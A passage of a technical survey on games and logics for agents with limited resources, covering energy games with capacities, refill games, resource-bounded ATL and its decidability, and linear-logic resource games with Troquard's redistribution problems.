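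Upper limits also make the single-agent problem harder, because a surplus can now hurt the agent. With only a lower bound, finding a safe infinite route takes polynomial time. With an upper bound as well, deciding whether the agent can reach a location at an exact level is PSPACE-complete, as Fearnley and Jurdziński showed. Two opponents with two or more resources face an EXPTIME-complete problem.

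*Bounding Average-energy Games* (Bouyer, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) studies games in which an agent tries to keep the long-run average of its energy level low. With several resources, determining the winner is decidable only if every resource level has both a lower and an upper bound.

### How many stores need a limit

The problem can be decidable even when some stores are unlimited. In the contests studied by Kupferman and Shamash Halevy, where each side has its own stores, the winner is computable exactly when each side has at most one unlimited store. An algorithm can then record the levels of the limited stores in the game's states, which leaves a game with at most one resource for each side.

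The same idea works for careful agents who share several resources when all but one have capacities. Unfolding the resources with capacities leaves a game with a single unlimited resource, which the credit method solves. In the game with two resources, it is enough to give the first a capacity of 3 and leave the second unlimited. Looping at a three times still leads to a solution, although looping six times would give agent 3 enough of the second resource to charge at c and leave.

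### Capacities on private stores

Brice's undecidability proof for private stores also needs levels that can grow without limit. Le Roux and Pauly (2016), in *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games*, give each agent a private store with a capacity. An agent's preferences depend on the smallest parity number that occurs infinitely often and on the lowest level its store ever reaches. They proved that such a game always has a Nash equilibrium in which every agent uses finite memory. For three agents, ten states and levels that range over 100 units, their bound on the memory is about ten million bits. The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it meets a controller's objective.

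In *Endogenous Energy Reactive Modules Games*, Gutierrez, Hyland and colleagues study games in which agents move simultaneously, have LTL goals, and lose any energy beyond the capacity of their own store. An agent with too little energy for a move cannot choose it, as in a vector addition system. Deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies a given formula is 2EXPTIME-complete, and so is deciding whether all of them do.

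They prove the upper bounds by translating the game into one without energy. The translation takes only polynomial time because their model describes agents by short programs over on-off variables instead of listing every state. Seven such variables can store an energy level between 0 and 100, so the description grows only slightly, although the number of states it represents grows by a factor of about 100.

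Gutierrez and colleagues also let agents give each other energy before the game starts. In some games no set of gifts is stable, because some agent would always rather change its own. Deciding whether a stable set exists is again 2EXPTIME-complete. Gutierrez and colleagues exclude unlimited stores as physically unrealistic, and they expect that allowing them would lead to undecidability.

### Resources that agents only consume

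If agents start with a stock and no edge produces anything, resource levels never exceed the starting stock. An arena with ten states and a starting stock of (100, 100) therefore has the same 102,011 combinations as before, and the unfolding describes the game exactly because no store can overflow.

The restriction rules out recharging the resource, so every successful play eventually uses only edges that consume none of it. This suits a mission with one tank of fuel but not a robot that returns to its dock each night to recharge.

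*As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) studies a related model in which each agent wants to reach a target at the lowest total cost. This objective replaces the fixed stock. Cooperative synthesis is PSPACE-complete in this setting.

### Refilling at fixed points

In *Efficient Controller Synthesis for Consumption Games with Multiple Resource Types*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2012) studied games that fall between pure consumption and free production. Every edge either uses resources or refills them. At a refill, the agent who needs the resource can raise its level to any amount. The opponent has no refill edges.

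One example comes from the public transport company of Brno, which wanted to replace the diesel vans of its emergency teams with gas-powered ones. The new vans have a shorter range and can refuel only at certain stations, while the opponent decides where the next breakdown happens. The two resources are fuel and time. A van can refill its time only at the garage, after at most 12 jobs. If the road map has n locations, the game has about 12·n² states. Solving it shows whether a van can always reach a station in time and how much delay the detours cause.

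An agent that can refill its resources does not need large reserves. In a game with d resources, |S| states and moves that use at most ℓ units, an agent that can win can do so without ever refilling any resource above d·ℓ·|S|. With two resources, 100 states and at most five units per move, this bound is 1,000 units of each resource. An algorithm can therefore record the levels up to the bound in the states, which makes the game finite.

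Deciding whether a given starting stock is enough is PSPACE-hard but takes at most exponential time, so it is easier than in games where edges can produce resources. If the number of resources and the size of ℓ are fixed, the refill version takes polynomial time.

These results concern only two opponents, and the bound on reserves doesn't carry over directly to equilibria, where the exact level can matter. Still, a short argument suggests that the equilibrium problem for careful agents with shared resources is also decidable. The undecidability proof relies on adding exactly 1 to a counter, so that the new level depends on the old one. After a refill, the new level doesn't depend on the old one, because the agent chooses it.

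Suppose an equilibrium needs the level at some state c to be exactly 3. The agents can add up what they will use between the last refill and c, and refill to that total plus 3. So an algorithm doesn't need to know the exact level after a refill. It can mark the level as "high", guess when it becomes small, and track the exact value from then on. To check the limits that failing agents impose, the algorithm only has to compare levels with finitely many fixed numbers, so finitely many marks are enough. It must also check that agents keep refilling any resource they never stop using.

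The algorithm must compute those limits first. A refill is equivalent to a state where an agent can add one unit as often as it likes, so the games against a deviating agent are energy parity games with several resources. Abdulla and colleagues' algorithm computes the minimal stocks for these games.

Some stores always refill to full capacity, like a battery swapped for a charged one. *Limit Your Consumption! Finding Bounds in Average-energy Games* (2015) studies games with such stores, in which an agent tries to keep the store's average level below a given bound. Deciding the winner is complete for exponential time, but deciding whether the agent can achieve some bound, however large, takes only polynomial time.

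### A fixed number of steps

If a game ends after T steps and each edge changes a level by at most W, no level can exceed T·W. An algorithm can therefore unfold the game into a finite one whose states record the number of steps taken as well as the levels. With ten states, two resources, 100 steps and changes of at most one unit, the unfolding has at most 10,303,011 states, the same bound as for three resources of capacity 100.

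The number of steps must be fixed in advance. Requiring only that the game end eventually doesn't help, because the undecidability proof already uses goals that agents reach after finitely many moves. The term "finite horizon" can mean either. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025) point out in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* that researchers in formal verification usually use it to mean "finite but unbounded", while the literature on decision processes uses it to mean a fixed number of steps.

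If the game lasts a fixed number of steps, the question becomes whether a program halts within that limit. The game built from the four-line program has a solution that takes 29 moves, but none if the game ends after 28. A deadline can also create equilibria. An agent who needs 50 charging loops to reach its own target has no reason to deviate when only 40 steps remain.

Equilibrium questions can remain hard even when a game has a deadline. Rajasekaran and Vardi study games without resources, in which moves can have random results and each agent wants to reach a target before the deadline. Working backwards from the last step always yields an equilibrium. They ask how hard it is to check whether given strategies form one. When the deadline is written in binary, this check is complete for exponential time for Nash equilibria. For subgame-perfect equilibria, which satisfy a stricter definition,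 it needs only polynomial space. An algorithm can do much of the subgame-perfect check in parallel, but the Nash check contains steps that must be done in sequence.

### Strategies with limited memory

Another option is to leave the stores unlimited and restrict the strategies. If the agents together may use at most m memory states, there are finitely many strategy profiles, and in a game with private stores an algorithm can run Brice's polynomial-time check on each. An agent that deviates may still use any strategy.

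Limiting strategies to m memory states has much the same effect as a deadline. On an arena with |S| states, the combination of state and memory must repeat within |S|·m moves, so the play enters a cycle by then. If a program runs for longer than this before halting, no equilibrium within the memory limit represents it, although one with more memory does.

Kupferman and Shamash Halevy showed that in games where both sides have their own stores, limiting the memory of the agent who wants to survive is enough to make the winner computable. Once an algorithm has fixed a strategy for that agent, only the opponent has choices left, and the question reduces to reachability in vector addition systems. The opponent may still use unlimited memory and stores.

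## Logics for what groups of agents can achieve with limited resources

An equilibrium depends on what every agent wants, but researchers on multi-agent systems have mostly studied a question with only one goal, which is whether a given group of agents can bring about an outcome within its budget, whatever everyone else does. They write such questions as formulas in a logic. For some of these logics, an algorithm can decide whether a formula is true in a given game with any number of resources, but for others the problem is undecidable even when the game has a single agent.

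### Alternating-time temporal logic

All of these logics extend alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in the 1990s. Here is a typical formula:

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ (safe U rescued)

The formula is true at a state if agents 1 and 2 have strategies that, whatever the other agents do, keep the game in safe states until it reaches a state where the rescue is complete. U stands for "until". The agents in the double brackets form the coalition, and all other agents are opponents.

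In these games all agents choose their actions simultaneously, and the combination of actions determines the next state. Turn-based games are the special case where only one agent has a real choice at each state.

The model-checking problem for a logic is to decide whether a formula is true at a given state of a given game. For ATL this takes polynomial time. The algorithm finds the states where the formula with the innermost strategy operator is true, labels them, and uses those labels to evaluate the next operator out. Model checking for ATL*, which allows any LTL formula after the brackets, is 2EXPTIME-complete, as is reactive synthesis.

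### Adding a budget

Resource-bounded ATL gives the coalition a budget. The formula ⟨⟨1, 2 | 3, 1⟩⟩ ◇goal is true if agents 1 and 2 can reach the goal with three units of one resource and one of another. As under the energy condition, the coalition must stay within its budget at every step.

In the first version, from 2010, actions could only use up resources. *Model checking coalitional games in shortage resource scenarios* (Della Monica, Napoli and Parente, 2013) gives the running time of this version's algorithm as the size of the game times the formula's length to the power 2r + 1, where r is the number of resources. For a formula of length 20, the second factor is 3.2 million with two resources and about 200 trillion with five.

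The version called RB±ATL also lets actions produce resources. Coalition members pool their resources, and their opponents' actions neither use nor refill this pool.

Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2018) give an example of a game with two agents in *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources*. At state s, agent 1 can use one unit of the second resource to produce two of the first, which moves the game to state t. At t, agent 2 can use one unit of the first resource to produce one of the second, which moves the game back to s. Agent 1 can also finish from t by using five units of the first resource.

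Alone, agent 1 needs a budget of (3, 1). Together the two agents need only (0, 1):

| Action | Levels afterwards |
|---|---|
| agent 1 produces at s | (2, 0) |
| agent 2 converts at t | (1, 1) |
| agent 1 produces at s | (3, 0) |
| agent 2 converts at t | (2, 1) |
| agent 1 produces at s | (4, 0) |
| agent 2 converts at t | (3, 1) |
| agent 1 produces at s | (5, 0) |
| agent 1 finishes from t | (0, 0) |

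### Why budget questions are decidable

Alechina, Logan, Hoang Nga Nguyen and Franco Raimondi proved in 2014 that model checking for RB±ATL is decidable, even though resource levels can grow without limit. Their algorithm tries each of the coalition's possible actions in turn and checks every reply the opponents could make. Along each branch, it tracks the resource levels and looks for repeated states.

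When the coalition wants to reach a goal, the algorithm abandons a branch if the game returns to a state with no more of any resource than before, because the loop gained nothing. If the game returns with more of some resource and no less of the others, the coalition can repeat the loop as often as it likes, so the algorithm marks that resource as available in any amount. In the example, the first return to s raises the levels from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The algorithm marks the first resource and finds the winning strategy without going through the other loops.

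If the coalition instead wants to keep something true forever, it needs a loop with no net loss of resources, as in two-player games. A coalition that can build up as much of a resource as it likes has enough for any finite task, but it still cannot repeat forever a loop that consumes more of that resource than it produces. Dickson's lemma again guarantees that the search ends.

Formulas can also contain other budgets. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Resource-Bounded Logics*, give the example of a space mission:

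⟨⟨1, 2 | 100⟩⟩ ((⟨⟨1, 2 | 0⟩⟩ next abort) U (⟨⟨1 | 0⟩⟩ □orbit))

With 100 units of energy, the two agents can reach a position from which agent 1 can stay in orbit without using energy, and until then they can always abort without using energy. The inner budgets are fixed numbers, so whether an inner formula is true depends only on the state, not on how much energy the agents have left. The algorithm can therefore compute labels from the inside out, as for ordinary ATL.

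### The exact complexity

The decidability proof came with an EXPSPACE lower bound. Alechina, Bulling, Demri and Logan later showed that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. They split each round of the game into two half-steps. First the coalition commits to its actions, which changes the resource levels. Then the opponents choose theirs, which determines the next state but leaves the levels unchanged. This is a single-sided game on a vector addition system, so the known algorithms for such games apply. A translation in the other direction gives the matching lower bound and needs only two agents.

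| Case, with costs in binary | Complexity |
|---|---|
| any number of agents and resources | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| the same, with any LTL formula after the brackets | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| a fixed number of resources, at least four | EXPTIME-complete |
| a single agent | EXPSPACE-complete |

Alechina and colleagues quote a running time for these games that is polynomial in the number of states and the largest cost when the number of resources is fixed. Model checking for RB±ATL therefore takes polynomial time if the number of resources is fixed and costs are written in unary.

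Published claims about the single-resource case conflict. *The Virtues of Idleness* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2017) reports that the problem is PSPACE-complete. The 2018 complexity paper derives NP-hardness from a theorem about reaching an exact value in one-counter systems, but a coalition only needs to have enough of the resource. Francesco Belardinelli and Stéphane Demri proved in 2021 that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for one agent with one resource.

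With several agents, each strategy operator amounts to an energy parity game like those of Chatterjee and Doyen. The opponents in these games need only positional strategies, so every *no* answer about a single operator has a short proof. Since a formula has a limited number of operators, the whole problem is very unlikely to be PSPACE-hard.

### Finding the budget

A designer with no particular budget to check may want to know how much a task requires. In the complexity paper, Alechina and colleagues replace the numbers in the formula with variables and compute all the values that make it true. As in contests between two opponents, the minimal sufficient budgets determine all the other sufficient ones, and the algorithm of Abdulla and colleagues computes the minimal ones. For the two-agent game above, the answer for agent 1 alone is at least three of the first resource and at least one of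 the second. For both agents together, it is at least one of the second.

The same variable can occur in two places, so a formula can require one amount to be enough for two different tasks. In *Parameterised Resource-Bounded ATL*, Alechina, Demri and Logan proved that finding the budgets is 2EXPTIME-complete for the ATL version, the same worst-case complexity as checking a given budget.

### Endowments, and what remains of them

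Bulling and Farwer's 2010 paper *On the (Un-)Decidability of Model Checking Resource-Bounded Agents* introduced a more general logic, Resource Agent Logic. An endowment lists how much of each resource each agent has. Resource Agent Logic allows two choices in writing a formula that RB±ATL does not.

The first is whether only the coalition's actions consume resources, or the opponents must also draw on their own endowments to act.

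The second is whether an inner strategy operator gives the agents a fresh endowment or lets them continue with whatever they have left. In the formulas here, "rest" in place of a number means the latter.

*The Virtues of Idleness* shows how much these choices matter with the example of a robot that has to reach a position from which it can report to its base forever. Each move uses two units of energy. Once in position, the robot alternates between sending a message, which uses one unit, and charging, which produces one, so it needs one unit to start the cycle. The environment can use one unit of its own energy to obstruct the robot once on its way, which forces the robot to make a second move. The robot needs the following amounts of energy to get into position.

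| | Then continues with what remains | Then receives one fresh unit |
|---|---|---|
| The environment pays and has no energy | 3 | 2 |
| The environment does not pay | 5 | 4 |

The formula for the bottom left case is ⟨⟨robot | 5⟩⟩ ◇⟨⟨robot | rest⟩⟩ □in position. Unlike in the space mission, whether the inner formula is true depends on the level as well as the state. Any formula about a plan with two stages and one battery has this form.

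The papers also differ on whether members of a coalition can share resources. Bulling and Farwer allow it. In *The Virtues of Idleness*, each agent can use only its own resources, because a coalition can split up in an inner formula, and it must then be clear which agent owns which resources.

### A formula that tests for zero

Bulling and Farwer proved that model checking is undecidable for most versions of their logic. One of their encodings needs only one agent and two resources. It starts from a two-counter automaton in which every transition specifies, for each counter, whether it must be zero or positive. The agent chooses the transitions, and its two resource levels store the counters' values.

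The costs below follow the 2017 paper, which closes a gap in the original. In the original, agent 1 could falsely claim that a counter was positive if the transition then added to that counter.

A transition from location l to l′ might require x to be zero and y to be positive, then add 1 to x and subtract 1 from y. For this transition, the game has a new state u between l and l′.

| Edge | Change in (x, y) | Purpose |
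|---|---|---|
| l → u | (0, −1) | agent 1 can afford this only if y is positive |
| u → l′ | (+1, 0) | this restores the unit of y and changes the counters |
| u → error | (−1, 0) | agent 1 can afford this only if x is positive |

Agent 1 has no wish to go to the error state, and the edge exists only so that the formula can refer to it:

⟨⟨1 | 0, 0⟩⟩ ((¬⟨⟨1 | rest⟩⟩ next error) U halt)

The formula is true if agent 1, starting with no resources, can reach the halting state without ever having enough resources to take the edge to the error state.

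| Levels at l | Levels at u | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | the error edge is too expensive, and agent 1 arrives at l′ with (1, 1) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 1) | agent 1 could afford the error edge, so the play does not satisfy the formula |
| (0, 0) | none | agent 1 cannot afford the first edge |

The costs enforce the requirement that y is positive, and the formula enforces the requirement that x is zero, so agent 1 can make the formula true only by following the automaton correctly until it halts. An algorithm for model checking would therefore decide the halting problem.

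The inner operator has to use the resources that remain, since with a fresh endowment it would not test the current level. It also has to be negated, because otherwise the formula could only require that agent 1 have enough of a resource.

### Other ways to encode a program

If the opponents' actions also consume resources, the formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ ◇halt, which has no nested strategic operator, can express that a two-counter program halts. Both agents start with no resources. Agent 1 runs the program, and agent 2 keeps a copy of both counters in its own resources. When agent 1 claims that counter x is zero, agent 2 can move to a failure state by using one unit of its own x, which it has only if the claim is false.

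Agent 2 must keep its copy up to date for this to work. After each step by agent 1, agent 2 can either make the same change to its own stores or do nothing. If it does nothing, the game goes to a halting state and agent 1 wins, so agent 2 has a reason to keep the copy correct. Brice's undecidability proof for private stores also depends on two agents with equal levels.

One type of resource is enough for undecidability if there are more agents, because each agent has its own store. In the encoding with the nested formula, two agents with one store each can replace the single agent with two stores. In the encoding with an opponent, Alechina and colleagues use four agents, two to run the program and two to check it.

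According to Bulling and Farwer, restricting the coalition to strategies that depend only on the current state does not make the problem decidable either. Limiting memory does help with equilibrium problems, but a strategy operator covers everything the opponents could do, with no limit on their memory. A formula can therefore be written so that an opponent runs the program while the coalition only supplies the resources.

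*The Virtues of Idleness* sorts the versions of the logic as follows.

| Who pays | What inner operators start from | If every agent can always do nothing for free | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| the coalition | a fresh endowment | decidable | undecidable |
| the coalition | either, but with no negated operators | decidable | undecidable |
| the coalition | either | undecidable | undecidable |
| the coalition and the opponents | a fresh endowment | undecidable | undecidable |

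The second row is the paper's main positive result. It covers the robot's two-stage plan and a formula about robots that must safely reach a place from which they can carry out a rescue on their remaining battery charge. The algorithm extends the search for RB±ATL. When it reaches a state where the second stage might begin, it starts a new search with the current resource levels.

The 2017 paper leaves the complexity of this version open and conjectures that it is 2EXPTIME-complete.

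### Why doing nothing matters

In the first two rows of the table, decidability depends only on whether agents have an idle action, which uses no resources and is available at every state. The idle action matters because of how the logic treats an agent who is stuck.

Under this definition, a strategy succeeds if every infinite play it allows meets the goal. Plays that stop because an agent lacks the resources for any action don't count. This makes a zero test possible even when only the coalition's actions consume resources and each strategic operator starts with a fresh endowment. When agent 1 claims that x is zero, the opponent can challenge the claim by moving the game to a state where agent 1's only action uses a unit of x and leads to the error state. If x is zero, the play stops there and doesn't count against the strategy.

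- If x is positive, agent 1 can pay, so the play continues through the error state and violates the formula (¬error) U halt.
- If x is zero, agent 1 cannot pay. The play stops there and doesn't count against the strategy.

Agent 1 therefore does better when x runs out than when a unit is left. This breaks the monotonicity that the usual algorithms for contests depend on.

An idle action removes this effect. Agent 1 can then do nothing forever in the challenge state, so the play never reaches the halting state and the goal fails even if the claim was true. The opponent could therefore make every honest run fail. The decidability theorem implies that no other construction can avoid this problem.

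Taken literally, the published definition is too permissive. At the first opportunity, agent 1 could choose an action that it lacks the resources for, which would leave no infinite play, so the strategy would succeed trivially. The encoding works if a strategy must also leave at least one infinite play.

Alechina and colleagues noted in their work on RB±ATL that the problem is also decidable without an idle action if plays that stop early must meet the goal like any others. This settled a case that Bulling and Farwer had left open.

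RB±ATL has a stricter definition, under which the coalition must have enough resources for every action its strategy prescribes on every play. A strategy that leaves the coalition stuck is invalid, so the coalition cannot benefit from getting stuck. Accordingly, the 2018 complexity paper shows that model checking stays in 2EXPTIME without an idle action, even with LTL goals.

The idle action also ensures that if a coalition can achieve something within a budget, any larger coalition can too, because the extra members can idle without using resources. Without an idle action, they may have to take actions that exceed the budget.

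### A shared pool that agents buy from

In Resource Agent Logic every agent has its own stock, and in RB±ATL only the coalition's stock matters. Neither logic models a shared pool, as in a fishery or a fuel market, where what one side takes is no longer available to the other. Della Monica, Napoli and Parente study a logic with a shared pool, called Priced Resource-Bounded ATL.

All agents draw resources from a shared pool and may return them to it. The only private resource is money, which agents need to buy from the pool. The price of a resource can depend on how much is left, the state of the game and who is buying, so a scarce resource can become more expensive. The budget in a formula is now an amount of money for each agent. In a car race, for example, a driver with little money may have to refuel before the price of fuel goes up.

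The opponents have unlimited money, so a successful strategy must work however much they spend. But they can't buy a resource once the pool has run out of it. If one unit is left and the opponents need it for a harmful action, the coalition can prevent that action by buying the unit first. This is impossible in the budget logics above, because the opponents' actions are always available.

A pool whose level limits both sides makes the game two-sided, and two-sided games are undecidable with two unlimited counters. Della Monica and colleagues avoid this by requiring that no resource exceed its initial amount. Agents can release resources that someone took earlier, like memory that a program has finished with, but they cannot add to the total. This makes the game finite, as capacities do. Formulas can also test whether exactly a certain amount is left in the pool, which would cause undecidability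 if levels were unlimited.

Model checking for this logic is EXPTIME-complete. The hardness proof simulates Turing machines with a limited amount of tape. The problem remains hard when the number of agents is fixed, even if either the number of resources or the size of the amounts is also fixed, as long as the other can grow.

### Ability and equilibrium

*The Virtues of Idleness* contains a formula about a bank robbery:

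⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ ◇(rob ∧ ⟨⟨1 | rest⟩⟩ ◇escape)

A formula can express that agents 1 and 2 can rob the bank together in such a way that agent 1 can then escape alone with the resources that are left. The formula can be true even if agent 2 always ends up in prison, because a strategy operator assumes that the members of the coalition cooperate. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, no agent has committed to cooperate. A strategy operator also assumes that the opponents might do anything, including things that harm themselves.

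For a controller with goal φ₁, the two notions line up as follows, where each condition implies the next.

1. The controller can achieve φ₁ alone, whatever the others do.
2. The controller has a strategy that achieves φ₁ in every equilibrium containing it.
3. Some equilibrium achieves φ₁.
4. All the agents can achieve φ₁ if they work together.

With careless agents, the three-agent game from the first section meets the fourth condition but not the third. The agents can bring the token to E12 by working together, but the token does not reach E12 in any equilibrium.

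Ability nevertheless appears inside the definition of an equilibrium. The winning set Wᵢ, which decides whether a careless agent would deviate, is the set of states where the ATL formula ⟨⟨i⟩⟩φᵢ is true. For careful agents, whether agent i would deviate also depends on the level, so the formula needs "rest":

φ₁ ∧ □(x ≥ 0) ∧ (¬φ₂ → □¬⟨⟨2 | rest⟩⟩φ₂) ∧ … ∧ (¬φₙ → □¬⟨⟨n | rest⟩⟩φₙ)

This is the test for equilibrium plays in the notation of these logics, provided that every agent's moves change a single shared store. It contains negated strategy operators that start from the remaining resources, the same combination that Bulling and Farwer used to encode a program with a single agent. The negation is necessary because an agent that fails under the plan keeps to it only if it cannot succeed from its current position. The fragment that allows remaining resources but no negated operators therefore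 cannot express this condition directly, although it can express the robot's plan.

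## One-shot games in which agents contribute or compete for resources

In some models of agents with limited resources, all agents act once, at the same time. Each agent has finitely many choices, so an algorithm can list every strategy profile. The hard part is deciding which goals a given collection of resources can satisfy, and in one version of these games that problem alone is undecidable.

### Coalitions that pool what they own

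Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne introduced coalitional resource games in 2006. A game consists of agents, resources and goals, with the amount of each resource that every agent owns and every goal uses. Each agent is satisfied by any one of several goals. According to the summary in *Resource Task Games* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2025), a coalition is successful if its pooled resources can achieve at least one goal of every member. One goal can satisfy several members.

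Deciding whether a given coalition is successful is NP-complete, even with a single resource. Suppose every goal uses one unit and the coalition owns k units. The coalition then succeeds if some k goals include at least one from each member's set of goals, and checking this is the NP-complete hitting set problem. Chitnis, Hajiaghayi and Liaghat (2011), in *Parameterized Complexity of Problems in Coalitional Resource Games*, studied how the difficulty depends on separate parts of the input. For example, if there are only ten goals, an algorithm can try all 1,024 sets of them.

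Newman and colleagues replace the goals with tasks that agents can complete to different degrees. In their example, three power plants can supply 40, 60 and 100 units of energy. A company pays each plant in a coalition for the coalition's whole output, up to 100 units. An agreement among all three plants is stable if no group of them could all do better by making a different one. This happens exactly when the plants supply 100 units in total. If they supply less, all three gain if each adds a little, and if they supply more, they can all cut back without losing any payment.

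These models assume that the members of a coalition keep their agreements. The other models in this section don't, so they use Nash equilibria.

### A logic that keeps count

Ordinary logic ignores quantities. If "there is flour" is true and flour implies bread, then "there is bread" is true, and "there is flour" remains true as well. In linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, a formula stands for one unit of a resource, and a proof uses it up. For example:

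flour, flour, flour ⊸ bread ⊢ bread ⊗ flour

The left side lists two sacks of flour and a breadmaker. The symbol ⊸ stands for a process that turns one thing into another, ⊗ means "both together", and ⊢ means that the left side can become the right side. One sack becomes bread and the other is left over. The two sacks cannot become two loaves, because the breadmaker is also a resource, and it can be used only once in the proof.

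Linear logic also distinguishes two kinds of choice. The formula "chocolate & drink" describes a vending machine where the buyer picks one of the two. The formula "aubergine ⊕ asparagus" describes a side dish that depends on the season, so the diner must accept either.

In linear logic, a proof must account for leftover resources. The three resources above do not yield bread alone, because a sack of flour remains. They do in affine logic, a variant that lets a proof discard anything it doesn't need.

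### Checking an equilibrium means finding proofs

In *Individual Resource Games and Resource Redistributions*, Troquard (2017) uses these logics to describe games. Each agent has a bag of formulas and a goal, which is also a formula. An agent contributes some of its formulas to a common pool and succeeds if the whole pool yields its goal. Success is determined separately for each agent, so if two agents both want the only loaf in the pool, both succeed.

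To check whether a profile is an equilibrium, an algorithm has to decide what the resources on the table yield. Troquard shows that this step is unavoidable even with one agent. Any question of whether resources Γ yield δ can be turned into a game where a single agent has the goal δ and a bag containing Γ and a ready-made δ. The agent can always succeed by putting the ready-made δ on the table, so putting Γ there instead is an equilibrium exactly when Γ yields δ.

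The choice of logic thus determines how hard the games are.

| What the formulas can describe | Does the table yield the goal? | Is this profile an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| bundles of units, with leftovers allowed | PTIME | PTIME |
| bundles and processes that work once | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| the same, with both kinds of choice | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| full linear logic | undecidable | undecidable |
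| full affine logic | decidable | decidable |

The length of the proofs explains most of this table. In the second row, a proof uses each formula once, so it is short, but finding it means deciding which process gets which unit. In the third row, a proof may have to cover every combination of choices that the agent doesn't control, so it can be exponentially long. Full linear logic adds "!", which marks resources that a proof can use any number of times. For example, a breadmaker that never wears out is !(flour ⊸ bread). With such resources, nothing limits the length of a proof.

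### Counters on the table

Patrick Lincoln and colleagues proved in 1992 that full linear logic is undecidable by simulating two-counter machines. A simplified version of the simulation uses the four-line program from the first section, which moves two units from x to y and then halts. The table holds a token for the current line and one token for each unit in x and y. Reusable processes represent the instructions.

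| Process | What it does |
|---|---|
| line1 ⊸ line2 ⊗ x | adds 1 to x |
| line3 ⊗ x ⊸ line4 | subtracts 1 from x, which requires a unit of x |
| line3 ⊸ halt ⊕ check | claims that x is zero |
| check ⊗ y ⊸ check | discards a unit of y |
| check ⊸ done | ends the check |

The halting line has similar processes that discard the units of both counters and then produce "done". The goal is to have "done" and nothing else left over.

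The zero test uses ⊕, the choice that the agent doesn't control. The proof must reach "done" from both "halt" and "check". From "check" it can discard units of y but not of x, so a false claim that x is zero leaves a unit of x unused and the proof fails. The resources therefore yield "done" exactly when the program halts.

Combined with Troquard's one-agent game, this makes it undecidable whether a single agent that acts once has a reason to change its choice. The games on graphs need a second agent to test the controller's claims, but this game does not, because the logic does not allow leftover resources.

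Affine logic removes the test by allowing a proof to discard the extra x token. Alexei Kopylov proved in 1995 that full affine logic is decidable, so checking an equilibrium is also decidable, because an algorithm only has to answer finitely many questions about what the table yields. A surplus does no harm, which helps here as it does in contests over energy.

### Agents who give everything, and agents who hold back

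Affine logic also makes the decidable cases easier. If an agent can succeed by contributing some of its bag, it can also succeed by contributing all of it, so the only deviation an algorithm has to check for each agent is contributing everything. With n agents, 2n checks of what the contributed resources yield are enough. If leftover resources can spoil a goal, an algorithm may have to consider every subset of the bag.

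In affine logic, the profile in which everybody contributes everything is therefore always an equilibrium. Nobody has anything to add, and taking something back never helps. This is an odd prediction for agents who care about their belongings, so Troquard also studies parsimonious agents. They want first to succeed, but between two profiles in which they do equally well, they prefer the one where they contribute a strictly smaller part of their bag.

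Games with parsimonious agents may have no equilibrium. An example is a game in which two agents each own one unit of A, agent 1 wants one unit on the table, and agent 2 wants two.

| On the table | Who changes its mind |
|---|---|
| nothing | agent 1 adds its unit and succeeds |
| agent 1's unit | agent 2 adds its unit and succeeds |
| both units | agent 1 takes its unit back, since agent 2's is enough |
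| agent 2's unit | agent 2 fails anyway, so it takes its unit back |

An earlier version of this work, Troquard's *Nash Equilibria And Their Elimination In Resource Games*, introduced the same model as "ideal resource games". Its algorithm for parsimonious agents did not check the case in the last row, where an agent fails and still contributes something. The 2017 paper adds this check.

### Moving resources between agents

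An outside authority may be able to change the equilibria by redistributing the agents' resources before the game starts. In Troquard's example of a divorce, Ann owns an alarm clock and wants a year's supply of bread, while Bernard owns a breadmaker and two years' worth of flour and wants the clock. Both are parsimonious, and neither can get what they want by contributing, so in the only equilibrium neither contributes anything. If an arbitrator gives Ann the breadmaker and half the flour, and gives Bernard the clock and the rest of the flour, both get what they want in the only equilibrium.

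Troquard studies two problems about a given outcome, meaning a particular set of contributed resources. Rational elimination is the problem of deciding whether some redistribution leaves no equilibrium with that outcome, and rational construction is that of deciding whether some redistribution creates one.

Another of Troquard's examples shows why these are different questions. Alan wants to drink some water and to get oxygen for his fish, which wants only the oxygen. Alan owns the ability to drink one unit of water and to run electrolysis once, which turns two units of water into hydrogen and oxygen. The fish owns three units of water. The agents are parsimonious, and leftover resources do no harm.

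| Who owns what | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Alan can drink and run electrolysis, the fish has the water | only the empty table |
| Alan can drink and has the water, the fish can run electrolysis | the empty table, and one where both succeed |
| Alan has everything | only the one where both succeed |

In the first row, the fish supplies at most two units of water, because that is all it needs to get its oxygen, and Alan goes thirsty. The second arrangement creates a good equilibrium, but only the third removes the bad one, which persists in the second because neither agent can make oxygen alone. Cooperative and non-cooperative synthesis differ in a similar way.

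To decide elimination, an algorithm needs to examine only one redistribution per agent, the one that gives that agent everything. If any redistribution eliminates an outcome, some agent has a profitable deviation under it, and that agent still has the deviation when it owns everything. Troquard gives no comparable shortcut for construction, where the general algorithm guesses a redistribution and then checks the equilibrium.

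If the logic has both kinds of choice, all three problems are PSPACE-complete, whether or not leftovers do harm and whether or not agents are parsimonious. If provability is in NP, the problems are in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between NP and PSPACE in which each level allows one more switch between "there is" and "for every".

| Question | Leftovers spoil a goal | Leftovers do no harm |
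|---|---|---|
| Is this profile an equilibrium? | second level | polynomial time with an NP solver |
| Can a redistribution eliminate this outcome? | second level | polynomial time with an NP solver |
| Can a redistribution construct it? | third level | second level |

These are upper bounds. The lower bounds are only NP-hardness or coNP-hardness, so the exact complexity is open. Troquard suspects it lies above the lower bounds.

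### When the pool cannot serve everyone

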